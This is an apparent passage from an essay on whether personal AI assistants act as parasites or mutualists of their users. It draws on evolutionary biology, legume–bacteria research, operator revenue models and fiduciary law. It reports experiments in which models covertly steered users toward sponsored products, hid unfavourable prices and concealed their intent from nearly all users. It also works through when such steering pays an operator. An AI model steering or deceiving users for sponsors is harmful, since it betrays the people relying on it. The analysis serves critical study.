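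The largest change since then came on February 13, 2026, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, as Small (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*. The company faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned the model, and only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could mean about 100,000 people. Many of them were deeply attached to the model, and OpenAI withdrew it against their wishes.

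The phenomenon seems to have shrunk. In online discussion of Douglas's essay, a moderator of a Reddit forum on AI risk estimated that the forum was receiving between a third and a half as many such posts as before. Another participant rechecked a set of known cases in December 2025 and found only about half still active. These are informal impressions, but the December check suggests that the decline began before OpenAI withdrew the model, and so that the withdrawal doesn't fully explain it.

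Some personas outlasted the models they ran on. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a new home* described users moving their companions from GPT-4o to Claude. One user had added a separate voice generator to recreate the old persona's voice. Moving gave them limited security, because Anthropic had promised only not to retire Claude Opus 4.5 before November 24, 2026. A description of a persona can therefore survive the loss of a model, but each move takes effort from a committed user.

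Evidence on the style of self-spreading text is mixed. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread among groups of language models, lists recurring themes that include echoes and mirrors, the model as a carrier of memory, and an inevitable "great convergence". The interest in persistence fits the prediction about behaviour that helps a pattern spread. The mystical vocabulary fits less well with the prediction that decoration would drift, unless the vocabulary itself helps the pattern spread, a possibility Douglas had allowed for. These themes came from seed prompts used in experiments among models, so they are weak evidence about what has spread among people.

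The prediction that strains would specialise has little support so far. The pairs that Lopez described in 2025 often combined several kinds of project, and Douglas had said that such mixing would count against the theory. Later reports cover how many cases there are rather than how they differ. Douglas had also warned that strains would take longer to separate if the affected population stayed small. For now, a persona style that depended heavily on one model explains the record at least as well as a growing population of specialised parasites. The list of routes is still useful, because an assessor can check whether each one lets text spread without benefiting the user.

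### Design, selection and domestication

Critics of the parasite comparison object that developers train these models rather than breed them. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce prediction errors or raise a reward. Copies of the finished weights are exact, so they don't accumulate the small random errors that natural selection acts on. On this view, an assistant's exploitation of its user would be a tactic rather than an adaptation that evolved over many generations. A capable reasoner might adopt the tactic because it served some goal and drop it when it stopped working.

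An assessor would look for different things under the two accounts. An adaptation should appear gradually, and the history of how it spread should explain it. A tactic could appear suddenly in a model whose predecessors all behaved well, if the model has a suitable goal and an opportunity. Examining past versions would then give little warning, so the assessor would have to test how the current model behaves when exploiting the user would help it achieve its goal.

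Selection still takes place around training, however. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares gradient descent to the growth of a single organism, and natural selection to the choices developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use, copy or ban. A company may train several candidates, test them, release one and build its successor from it. Although the variation is deliberate and the copying is exact, the choice still determines which tendencies continue. The company doesn't need to know why its choice performs well. For example, an operator might keep a notification design because it raises daily use, without realising that it does so by making people anxious.

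In *The Selfish Machine?*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich agree with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that competition among AI systems meets the conditions for natural selection, but they deny that it must produce selfish machines. They point out that dog breeding meets the same conditions and has produced many meek and obedient animals. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and by that standard current AI is domesticated. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Engineers also redesign systems in large steps and borrow ideas from rival companies, which makes the process still less like natural evolution.

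Domestication does not guarantee safety, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, because the result depends on what the breeder wants. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the standard and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without anyone directing it. They think the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring. Farmers selected cattle for traits that left the animals as easy to control as before, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may make it harder to control. They also object that the comparison overlooks how many people select AI. A company may select for docility, but a platform that uses its model may then select for engagement, and anyone can copy and modify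 an open-weight model.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Boudry replies that thousands of separate farmers bred the traditional crops, so having many breeders does not make selection blind. He adds that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. That example is not very strong, because a chess program has no access to anyone's mail or bank account. Boudry compares products designed for engagement to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. He says the harm such products do comes from the companies' pursuit of profit, not from blind evolution.

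This may settle the dispute about evolution, but it doesn't help the smoker. A farmer who breeds a sheepdog usually also works with it, so the breeder and the host are the same person. With Dots or Muse, the operator is the breeder and the user is the host. Whether such an assistant becomes a mutualist therefore depends largely on what the operator selects for. An assessor should ask which results the operator uses to decide whether to keep a version, because an operator with good intentions can still select for a harmful trait that its tests don't detect.

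### What vertical transmission would mean for an assistant

An assistant has successors rather than offspring in the ordinary sense. A new generation begins when the user upgrades or renews the assistant and something from the old version carries over to the new one. Transmission is vertical if what the assistant has learned passes only to the same user's next assistant, and if that user decides whether there will be a next one.

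A folder of memory files on the user's own disk comes close. The user gives the notes to the next model if they are useful and deletes them if they aren't. An adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on one person's data, would also qualify if it stayed under that person's control. Memory on an operator's servers may last only as long as the account does, but the user has to rely on the operator's promise not to reuse it elsewhere.

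Even strict vertical transmission does little to improve an assistant if only one version of it exists. Koga's team could select for better bacteria because it had many insects to choose from. A user could do this on a small scale by keeping two adapters, trying each for a month and building on the better one. The user would have to judge the adapters by their results, not by which memories have lasted, because a memory can last just because it is a nuisance to replace.

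### A user and an AI as one evolutionary unit

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey considers vertical transmission in its literal sense, from parents to children. He asks how a person and an AI could become one evolutionary individual, a unit on which natural selection acts as a whole, much as the ancestors of mitochondria became part of a larger cell. For selection to act on these pairs, they would have to differ in ways that affect how many children the humans have, and the children's pairs would have to resemble their parents'. Human genes already provide part of that resemblance. Rainey suggests that a rule requiring parents to copy the contents of their AI devices to their children's devices would provide the rest.

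An experiment with bacteria shows how an outside rule can make selection act on a partnership. The researchers started 60 communities in small wells, each with equal numbers of two strains that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Every 48 hours they kept 30 communities and started two new ones from samples of each. When they chose the 30 at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities with the most even mixture, both strains survived.

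The rule protected the slower partner, but the experimenters had chosen the standard, an even mixture of colours, which benefited neither strain. The same problem would arise with people. Rainey worries that a state, or a political or religious group, could influence what the devices pass on to bias people's behaviour toward its own goals.

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, suggest that such a process might end with AI coordinating human memory, behaviour and decisions while humans supply reproduction, energy and bodies. They compare this with the origin of complex cells from two ancient microbes, but note that AI is a human product and did not begin as a separate form of life.

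In a follow-up, *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey distinguishes three possibilities. AI systems may influence human evolution without reproducing, they may form lineages that enter partnerships with humans, or parents may pass them to their children. Only the last two could produce a new evolutionary individual. Today's large language models broadly fit the first description, which Rainey calls "persistence without descent", because developers retrain and update them but they do not reproduce independently. The Max Planck Society's press release, *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), stresses that the paper sets out how biologists could recognise a merger but does not predict one. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* is more sceptical of this use of the theory and argues that human social evolution may involve major transitions without producing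 new individuals.

These conditions offer little protection to someone who uses an assistant now. Selection on pairs would take human generations, and *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* puts the current number of AI generations per human generation at 25 to 120. The AI could therefore change many times, for reasons unrelated to the family, before the pair's success had any effect. Evolutionary success also doesn't guarantee welfare, since an assistant could lead its user to have more children and a worse life.

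A complete merger might not favour the human either. The microbe that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. Rainey warns that humans could likewise become an essential but subordinate part of the whole. In his example, a business stores its routines and training methods in an AI that people can copy to new sites. Competition would favour the combinations of people and AI that are copied most reliably, and each new business would keep the staff who followed the AI's routines. The combination could do well while the people in it had less and less say.

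### Gwern's Guardian Angels

A shared evolutionary fate would not give a person and an AI the same mind, as Shi (2026) points out in response to Rainey and Hochberg in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*. In *Guardian Angels* (2026), the writer Gwern proposes starting with the mind instead, using a model that learns to emulate one user's personality, values and preferences and then acts for that user. He has founded a startup to build such models, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

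The proposal begins from the problem that an agent may have different goals from the person it works for. Gwern argues that today's chatbots serve the companies that own them, which have reasons to sell advertising and eventually to replace the user's work. A guardian angel would reduce this conflict by being as similar to the user as possible. It would also be harder to trick, because an ordinary chatbot will follow instructions from almost anyone, whereas a model of one person should refuse, as that person would, to email their passwords to a stranger.

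The system would start from a large pretrained model and keep adjusting its weights as new text from the user arrives, a technique called dynamic evaluation. When unsure about an action, it would ask the user and train on the answer, which should make the same mistake less likely. Correcting an ordinary chatbot does not change its weights. Gwern points to a training method called DAgger, in which a learner acts, an expert says what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the learner trains on those answers. Mathematical results limit how far such a learner can fall short of the expert.

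The adjustments to the weights would be close to vertical transmission, because one person's corrections would shape them and they would have no value to anyone else. This is an advantage over a persona that an operator chooses for millions of people.

The argument is weaker where Gwern calls the model trustworthy because it is "by definition" allied with its user. The definition describes a finished guardian angel, and training might produce something less. The mathematical guarantees also concern agreement with the user's answers, which can conflict with the user's welfare. A faithful model of someone who overspends when tired may overspend too, and faster. Gwern claims only that the approach can help individuals as part of a wider defence, and acknowledges that it leaves the larger problems of AI alignment unsolved.

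### When the base model comes from elsewhere

A guardian angel would still depend on a base model that the user did not select. Gwern's proposal relies on large pretrained models to learn quickly from a few corrections, and on periodic upgrades to keep up with attackers. Each upgrade would replace most of the assistant with something developers had chosen for their own reasons. Gwern complains that current open-weight models are tuned to do well on benchmarks and are useless to him, so developers are selecting them by a standard that has little to do with the user.

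A developer that cared only about users' welfare, and measured it perfectly, could still choose a model that harms some of them. Suppose version A leaves every user $10 a month better off. Version B leaves 95 of every 100 users $15 a month better off and the other five $60 a month worse off, perhaps because they are easily persuaded to buy things. The average gain is $10 with A and $11.25 with B ((95 × 15 − 5 × 60) / 100), so a developer that compares averages releases B. The assistant is then a parasite on the five users it harms, even though the developer chose it to benefit users overall.

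Private training might not help them. A user's corrections teach the model about the mistakes the user notices, and people who are easily persuaded may not notice the assistant persuading them. In situations the corrections never covered, the assistant will mostly do what the base model would do. Gwern's complaint about chatbots supports this concern. He finds that the personality instilled by their developers persists even when he gives them large amounts of his own writing. He expects changing the weights to work better than prompting, but a user still can't correct a tendency that nobody has detected.

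The user can reduce this dependence by choosing an open-weight base model, keeping a copy, and testing each new version on past decisions before adopting it. The tests should include cases where the seller's interest conflicts with the user's, because general competence is weak evidence of how a model will handle them. Refusing all upgrades would preserve the tendencies the user has tested, but would leave an old model defending the user's accounts against newer attackers.

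## Making the user's benefit the source of the assistant's income

If users who do well bring in more money than users who do badly, an operator has a reason to keep the helpful versions of its assistant even if nobody checks for harmful ones. Biologists call this automatic return of benefit partner fidelity feedback. They disagree about how many mutualisms it sustains, and their dispute helps show which ways of paying for an assistant could have the same effect.

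### Feedback or punishment

Legumes such as soybeans house bacteria in small swellings on their roots, called nodules. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them sugar. Soybeans give less to nodules whose bacteria supply no nitrogen. A plant might do this even if it had no means of punishing cheats, though it looks like a sanction. *I'll get mine, Jack* (Harvard University, 2010) describes this alternative, in which the plant treats a useless partner like infertile soil and a useful one like a patch of sunlight, and grows where it benefits from growing.

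In both accounts the bad partner does badly, so observing this can't decide between them. Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2010), in *Economic contract theory tests models of mutualism*, looked for a better test in the economics of employment. An employer who can't watch a worker all day can discourage slacking by tying the worker's pay to the success of the business. The employer can also threaten dismissal, which works only if the employer will carry out the threat even when keeping the worker would be cheaper. Economists call this commitment. A host that uses sanctions likewise must give up some of its own growth to punish a partner, whereas a host in a feedback relationship only does what is best for its own growth.

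The two accounts differ when the soil is rich in nitrogen. A plant that follows its own interest should shut down nodules it no longer needs, even if the bacteria in them are still working, while a plant that punishes cheating has no reason to do so. Legumes do shut down nodules when getting nitrogen from the soil takes fewer resources, and Weyl's team regarded this as essential to the argument.

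The team also considered the yucca, which drops flowers when moths have laid too many eggs in them. Plants also drop flowers and shoots after ordinary physical damage, so the yucca may not have evolved this response to control moths. Weyl and colleagues concluded that published data on both partnerships fitted feedback but not sanctions. In their model of how the two partners evolve together, hosts without costly punishment were also unlikely to evolve it. Since legumes pick up their bacteria from the soil, the result would mean that feedback can stabilise a mutualism without vertical transmission.

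### The reply from Kiers and colleagues

Toby Kiers, Ford Denison and two other biologists objected in a 2011 letter, *The biological reality of host sanctions and partner fidelity*. One objection was that a host usually has many symbionts at once. Suppose a bacterial strain saves 3 units of energy by withholding 10 units of benefit from its plant, and the plant normally returns half of any benefit to its bacteria. A strain that has the plant to itself loses 5 units and saves 3, so cheating leaves it worse off. If ten strains share the return equally, a cheating strain loses only 0.5 units and saves 3.

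Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2011) agreed in *Reply to Kiers et al* that this matters, but pointed out that plants are modular. A plant can withdraw resources from one root, flower or nodule and leave the others alone, so the loss falls on whichever partner is in that part. This feedback fails when good and bad partners are mixed within a part and the plant can't treat them differently.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about what counts as a "sanction". Kiers's group also thought that the plant was distributing its resources efficiently and that the harm to bad partners was a side effect, but called this a sanction. Weyl and colleagues reserved the word for a host that works out how its partner has behaved in order to punish it. The two groups also disagreed about the legume evidence. Kiers's team had made bacteria "cheat" by surrounding the roots with air that contained no nitrogen.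 Weyl's team replied that this tests a response to cheating only if the plant can't sense the missing nitrogen itself.

Modularity matters for an assistant because a subscription normally covers everything the assistant does. A user who is delighted with how it handles her calendar will probably renew even if its shopping advice costs her money. A plant has the same problem with a mixed nodule, where it can't starve the cheating bacteria without also starving the cooperative ones. The user could respond to each function separately if she paid for them separately or could give the shopping to a different assistant.

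### How serious is the threat of cheating?

Megan Frederickson, one of Weyl's co-authors, later argued in *Mutualisms Are Not on the Verge of Breakdown* (2017) that biologists had exaggerated the danger. If cheating usually benefited the cheater, mutualisms should often turn into parasitism, and Frederickson found little evidence that they do. The yucca moths that stopped pollinating are an exception. *Cheaters must prosper* (2015), a review by Emily Jones and colleagues, supports part of the argument. Researchers have described many poor-quality partners, but there is very little evidence that these partners benefit from their poor quality, which is part of the review's definition of cheating. Likewise, an assistant's bad recommendation may come from incompetence, and it is a sign of a conflict of interest only if somebody profits from it.

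Theorists have usually assumed that helping a partner is always costly. Grasso, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, dropped that assumption. They modelled a plant that is good at gathering carbon and a fungus that is good at gathering phosphorus. Both need both, and each grows only as much as its scarcer resource allows. If X and Y are the sizes of the plant and the fungus, their sizes after one step are

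X + min(αX + εY, X(1 − γ)) for the plant

Y + min(Y(1 − ε), βY + γX) for the fungus

Here α is how efficiently the plant gathers phosphorus, and β is how efficiently the fungus gathers carbon. The plant gives away a share γ of its carbon, and the fungus a share ε of its phosphorus.

Suppose the plant and the fungus both start at size 1 and gather their weaker resource at 10% efficiency. Without trade, each grows by 0.1 in the first step. If each gives away 40% of its speciality, each grows by 0.5. If the fungus gives only 20%, it still grows by 0.5, because carbon limits its growth and the extra phosphorus it keeps doesn't help. But the plant grows by only 0.3, so it has less carbon to share in the next step. After that step the fungus reaches a size of 2.17, compared with 2.25 if it had given 40%. Over ten steps, each partner would grow to about 58 times its original size if both kept giving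 40%, and to only 2.6 times without trade.

The researchers let the trading shares evolve under 231 combinations of the two efficiencies, with no sanctions or partner choice. A stable mutualism was possible in 66% of the combinations. In another 8% the stable outcome moved between mutualism and parasitism, and in 25% there was no stable outcome. No stable outcome existed when either partner was 95% or more self-sufficient. Whether a run reached the stable mutualism also depended on where it started. Some runs fell into a spiral in which each partner gained by damaging the other until one or both died out.

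This shows that feedback can be enough when conditions are favourable. Each plant has a single fungus, which avoids the problem of many partners sharing one host, and the fungus gives away something it has in surplus. By contrast, an operator that uses computing power on a user's insurance claim could have used or sold that power elsewhere, and it doesn't automatically share in the user's gain. If an assistant saves its user $1,000 a year and she spends 1% of that on the operator's other products, the operator receives $10. For most assistants, any stronger feedback has to come from how the operator charges.

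### Five ways to pay for an assistant

The useful comparison is between what the operator earns when the user benefits and what it earns when the assistant steers her, which means leading her to a choice that is worse for her and better for someone else.

| Source of income | If the user gains | If the assistant steers the user |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | More only if the gain makes her likelier to renew or upgrade | Nothing, unless a seller also pays |
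| Usage fees | More if good results lead her to assign more tasks | More if the assistant does needless work |
| Advertising | More if she comes back and sees more ads | More if answers lead her toward advertisers |
| Sales commission | More if a good purchase leads to others | More on each sale |
| Sale of data | Almost nothing | More if she discloses more |

With usage fees, the user usually pays for the assistant's work rather than the result. An agent that takes 40 steps to book a flight may earn its operator four times as much as one that takes ten. The user may also be unable to check the bill. Ander Artola Velasco and colleagues showed in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) that a company that charges by the token, the small unit of text a model processes, has an incentive to overstate how many it used. They proposed charging by the character, which the user can count.

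Commissions create a conflict of interest even if every seller pays the same rate. At 5%, a $400 television earns the operator $20, a $200 one earns $10, and advice to keep the old television earns nothing. The $300 refund from the earlier price-match example would cost this operator $15. If rates differ between sellers, the assistant also has a reason to prefer one shop to another. Cancelling the commission when the user returns a product would help, but only with purchases she regrets before the return period ends.

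Income from selling data depends least on the user's welfare. A buyer pays for what the records reveal about her, and may pay more if they show that she is ill. If an insurer later raises her premium, she is unlikely to connect the increase with something she told her assistant.

Charging a share of the user's savings comes closest to feedback, and some bill-negotiation services already do this. Suppose an assistant cuts a user's internet bill by $20 a month and its operator takes a quarter of the first year's savings. The operator earns $60, the user keeps $180, and if the bill doesn't fall, neither gets anything. But the operator earns only from savings it can count. It might put the user on a slower connection to reduce the bill, and it would earn nothing for helping her choose a better doctor.

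### Why a subscription rewards retention

A subscription has the advantage of removing the direct payment for steering. But a user who gains $500 a month from her assistant pays the same $20 as one who gains nothing, as long as both renew. The operator's income therefore depends on whether people stay. They may stay because they benefit, but also because of habit, affection for a persona, cheerful reports of work the assistant never did, or the trouble of moving two years of memories to another service.

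Some people keep paying for a subscription because they forget to cancel. In *Selling Subscriptions*, the economists Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney used payment-card records to study ten popular subscription services. When a bank replaces a customer's card, the customer has to enter the new number to keep a subscription, and many let it lapse instead. The economists estimated that inattention raised sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service, compared with what they would earn if customers cancelled as soon as a subscription was no longer worth its price.

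A flat fee can even make an assistant less profitable as it becomes more useful. If a user pays $20 a month and her tasks use $3 of computing, the operator keeps $17. If the assistant becomes so useful that her tasks use $15 of computing, the operator keeps $5. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found a similar pattern at gyms in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006). Members on a monthly contract of more than $70 went so seldom that they paid over $17 a visit, when they could have bought passes at $10 a visit.

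An operator could tie its subscription income more closely to the user's benefit by asking users to confirm renewal, pausing the fee when they stop using the service, or refunding a month in which the assistant achieved nothing. With each of these, the operator would lose income from people who get no benefit, so users can learn something about an operator from whether it offers them.

### When steering pays

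Many operators combine a subscription with money from sellers. They then have to weigh the extra income from steering against the risk of losing the user. If C is the extra commission, p the added chance that she leaves because of the steering, and V the income the operator still expects from her, steering pays when

C > p · V

Suppose a user pays $20 a month and would otherwise stay for another year, so her remaining value, V, is $240. Steering her to a purchase earns the operator an extra $20 but adds 5 percentage points to the chance that she leaves. The expected loss is 0.05 × $240, or $12, so the operator gains $8 on average. Steering would lose money if it raised the chance of her leaving by more than about 8.3 percentage points, or if V were more than $400.

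The formula leaves out the user's loss. Whether the purchase costs her $5 or $500 affects the operator only if it makes her more likely to leave, and she may never find out. The added chance of leaving is roughly the chance that she notices multiplied by the chance that she then leaves. If one user in ten notices and half of those leave, the added chance is 5%, as in the example.

Steering can stay profitable even when the operator repeats it. If the operator does this every month and 5% of the remaining users leave each time, it collects about $368 per initial user over the year instead of $240, even though 46% of those users have left by the end. An operator can therefore lose customers quickly and still earn more than an honest competitor, at least until it runs out of new customers.

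A personal assistant also has the information to identify users who are unlikely to leave if it steers them. Suppose the 5% is an average over two equal groups, and that steering adds 1% to the chance of leaving in one group and 9% in the other. Steering the wary group loses money, since the expected loss of $21.60 per person (9% of $240) exceeds the $20 gained. Steering the trusting group earns $17.60 per person, so the operator makes more by steering only that group than by steering everyone. The assistant then exploits the people who rely on it most, while the operator's figures for complaints and cancellations look excellent.

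These numbers leave out damage to the operator's reputation, which could be much larger than the loss of one customer if a journalist discovered the practice. They are also based on the assumption that the operator, or a model it has trained for revenue, acts on the calculation. But an operator that keeps whichever version earns more per user will reach the same result.

### How the main assistants are funded

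OpenAI has every kind of income in the table except, as far as it has announced, the sale of data. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes advertising as one part of a business that also includes subscriptions, services for companies, and usage fees for developers. When OpenAI introduced shopping inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that merchants would pay a small fee on completed purchases and that this would not affect which products ChatGPT showed. An assessment of a dot would need to establish whether purchases through ChatGPT Wallet carry such a fee.

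By the end of August 2026, less than 200 days after launch, ChatGPT's advertising was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers in October and over 1.2 billion weekly users. The company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the rate had reached $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). A rate measured just after a shopping holiday probably overstates a full year's income.

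OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, published when the ads began, makes the promise that matters most to users, that ads do not influence answers. It also says that ChatGPT labels ads and keeps them visually separate. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages, and the Plus and Pro plans have no ads. Dots are for people on Plus and higher plans, so under these terms advertisers should not be paying for a dot's attention.

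OpenAI promises to keep ads separate from ChatGPT's answers, but it chooses the ads partly by the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model works out what the user wants over several turns and runs the auction for the ad space. Even if OpenAI keeps its promise and the ads don't change any single answer, it still earns more from conversations about buying things than from conversations about grief, and could come to favour versions of ChatGPT that lead to more talk of buying things.

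The advertising figures also suggest that a free user's loyalty may be worth little. Dividing $3 billion by 1.2 billion weekly users gives $2.50 per user per year. This average is crude, because it includes subscribers who see no ads and ignores free users who may later subscribe. But if a user were worth $2.50 a year for four years, or $10 in total, a single $20 commission would be worth more than keeping her. The risk of losing her would then not protect her, and she would have to rely on OpenAI's promise, its concern for its reputation, and the law.

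Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. Since December 2025 it has used people's conversations with its general chatbot, Meta AI, to personalise the ads and posts they see. Its promise to keep conversations with Muse out of its advertising systems is therefore an exception to its usual practice, and users can't easily check whether Meta keeps it. By contrast, Anthropic promised in *Claude is a space to think* (2026) that its assistant would carry no ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers. It said its revenue came from business contracts and paid subscriptions. This arrangement removes the seller's payment, but the problem of retention remains.

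### Do models favour sponsors, and do users notice?

Shopping agents don't seem to favour sponsors by default. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah and colleagues had models choose products in a mock online shop while varying each product's price, position and labels. A "sponsored" tag made the models less likely to choose a product, though a product's position on the page also affected their choices.

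Instructions from an operator can change this. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Addison Wu, Ryan Liu and colleagues tested models in situations where the company's interest conflicted with the user's. Most of the models put the company first in many of these situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative in 83% of cases. GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase to bring up a sponsored option in 94%, and Qwen 3 Next hid unfavourable prices in 24%. The models' behaviour also varied with how wealthy the user seemed. These models are older than the one that runs Dots. The results show how models behave when an operator gives them such an incentive, not how often operators do so.

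Users are poor at detecting when an assistant steers them toward sponsored products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro report two experiments with 2,012 people. Each participant chose an e-book to keep, using either an ordinary search page or a conversation with a model. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". With the search page, 22% of participants chose a sponsored book, close to the 20% expected by chance. When a model promoted those books in conversation, 61% did. Most participants didn't notice the steering, and a "sponsored" label made no significant difference. When the researchers told the model to hide its intentions, fewer than 10% of participants detected them.

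The experiment doesn't show that the participants were worse off. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they may have been as good as the rest. Choosing a free book is also a minor decision, and people might be more careful with a mortgage. Still, the detection rate was below 10%, close to the figure in the steering example, so an operator can't treat satisfied users as proof that its assistant is loyal.

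Unlabelled advertising can make an assistant more popular. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2025), Brian Tang and colleagues gave 179 people a chatbot with no ads, labelled ads or unlabelled ads woven into its answers. Participants had trouble spotting the ads and rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly. When the researchers told them about the ads, they called the practice manipulative and intrusive. An operator that selected versions by user ratings would therefore have kept the unlabelled ads despite these objections.

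### A legal duty of loyalty

The law already addresses steering in some relationships. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, must put a client's interests before their own. They may not take secret payments from the other side, and a court can make them hand over the money even if the client lost nothing. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014), an agent had helped investors buy a hotel in Monte Carlo while collecting a €10 million commission from the seller. The UK Supreme Court held that the commission belonged to the investors.

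In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies as "information fiduciaries", because people trust them with sensitive information much as they trust a doctor. The companies could still show ads but could not use what they know about people to betray or manipulate them. Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman turned such duties into steps for developers in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A developer must identify whom the system serves, establish what their best interests are, and check that the design is loyal to those interests. Consumer Reports and Stanford University are working on similar standards for AI agents, including shopping agents, in a project called Loyal Agents.

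For a personal assistant, a strict duty would forbid undisclosed commissions, rankings that depend on what sellers pay, and using the assistant's memory of a user to find when she is easiest to persuade. It would probably allow a flat subscription. Advertising beside an answer is harder to classify, because whether the duty allowed it would depend on whether the ads affected the advice.

A court would first have to decide that the duty exists. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled that car dealers who arranged loans for their customers while receiving commissions from the lenders were not fiduciaries, because each dealer was plainly pursuing its own interest in selling a car. One buyer still won under a separate law on unfair credit, partly because the commission was 55% of the total cost of his loan. An operator could make the dealers' argument about an assistant that also sells things.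 The argument would be weaker if the operator advertised the assistant as working for the user, and a statute could settle whether the duty exists.

A breach is hard to prove from one conversation, because there is nearly always some reason to recommend the more expensive hotel. Better evidence would come from comparing the assistant's choices on the same requests with and without a commission at stake, or from the operator's internal records. US regulators used such records against Charles Schwab, whose automated investment adviser charged no advisory fee but kept part of each client's portfolio in cash, from which Schwab earned interest. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Schwab's own analyses had shown that the cash holdings would leave clients worse off in most market conditions, and Schwab had not told them. Schwab agreed in 2022 to pay $187 million, without admitting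 or denying the findings. Investment advisers are fiduciaries under US law even when software gives the advice, so a duty of loyalty for automated systems is already workable in one industry.

Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known case against the broader idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a company funded by targeted advertising can't easily be loyal to both shareholders and users. They also thought the duty was too vague to restrain the largest companies, and feared it would distract lawmakers from stronger measures such as limits on market power or on the business model itself. Their first point applies less to an operator funded by subscriptions, because the conflict is smaller, but it is a good reason to doubt that a duty alone would reform an operator funded by commissions.

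Consent is another weak point, because a client can usually permit a conflict of interest after full disclosure, and an operator could put that disclosure in terms of service that few people read. The e-book experiment suggests that even a clear label may not protect the user. A law could instead ban certain payments, which would be simpler to enforce but would also prevent some cheap or free services that people want.

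Each case also involves little money, and few people would sue over $20. If the only penalty is returning the commission, the operator in the steering example still profits as long as it has to repay in less than 40% of cases, because 60% of $20 covers the $12 it expects to lose from departures. For a user whose loyalty is worth almost nothing to the operator, steering would stay profitable unless it had to repay nearly every time. Regulators or group lawsuits would therefore need to enforce a duty of loyalty, with penalties well above what the operator made.

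## Giving the user penalties that work

Courts and regulators act late and only in some cases. A user can act sooner by withholding something the operator wants, such as next month's fee. Whether this changes how assistants behave depends on details that biologists have studied closely in legumes. These plants often can't choose their root bacteria in advance, but they can starve them later.

### Why root bacteria might cheat

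Root bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a usable form, which biologists call fixing it. This takes a lot of energy, and the bacteria fix far more than they need. A strain that fixed less could use the saved energy to multiply. Since several strains usually share a plant, that strain would bear only part of the resulting loss, as in the ten-strain example in the previous section.

Plants can't always keep such strains out. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* (2017) describes a test with two strains that were genetically identical except that one could not fix nitrogen. Pea plants could not tell them apart before the nodules formed, so any penalty had to come afterwards. A user is in much the same position with a new assistant, because she signs up based on its description and learns only later what it does with her bank account.

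### Stopping the bacteria from working

In the 2003 soybean experiment that Weyl's and Kiers's groups argued about, Kiers's team used one normal strain of soybean bacteria and replaced the nitrogen around the roots with argon, a gas the bacteria can't use. The team estimated that this cut nitrogen fixation to about 1% of normal. The working and non-working bacteria belonged to the same strain, so genetic differences between them could not explain the results.

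The team prevented bacteria from fixing nitrogen in whole plants, in half of a plant's root system and in single nodules. In each case, there were fewer bacteria in the nodules where they could not fix nitrogen. Overall, the reproductive success of these bacteria fell by about half. The team also counted bacteria outside the nodules, because only bacteria that get back into the soil can infect another plant. In the whole-plant test, about twice as many nitrogen-fixing bacteria as non-fixing bacteria reached the surrounding sand. Bacteria that had fixed nitrogen also survived better over five months in sand.

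The plants seemed to act by restricting oxygen, which fell inside the non-working nodules within 48 hours. A nitrogen shortage in the bacteria themselves seems unlikely to explain the result, because the team calculated that even 1% of normal fixation would have let the bacteria quadruple their numbers during the ten-day test on single nodules.

Kiers, Rousseau and Denison (2006), in *Measured sanctions*, then set nitrogen fixation at about 1%, 17%, 33%, 50% and 100% of its potential. The more nitrogen the bacteria fixed, the better they did, so the penalty appears to vary with performance. The penalty was also harsher when the researchers added nitrate, a form of nitrogen that plants can take up directly. This fits Weyl's feedback account too.

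### Experiments that found no penalty

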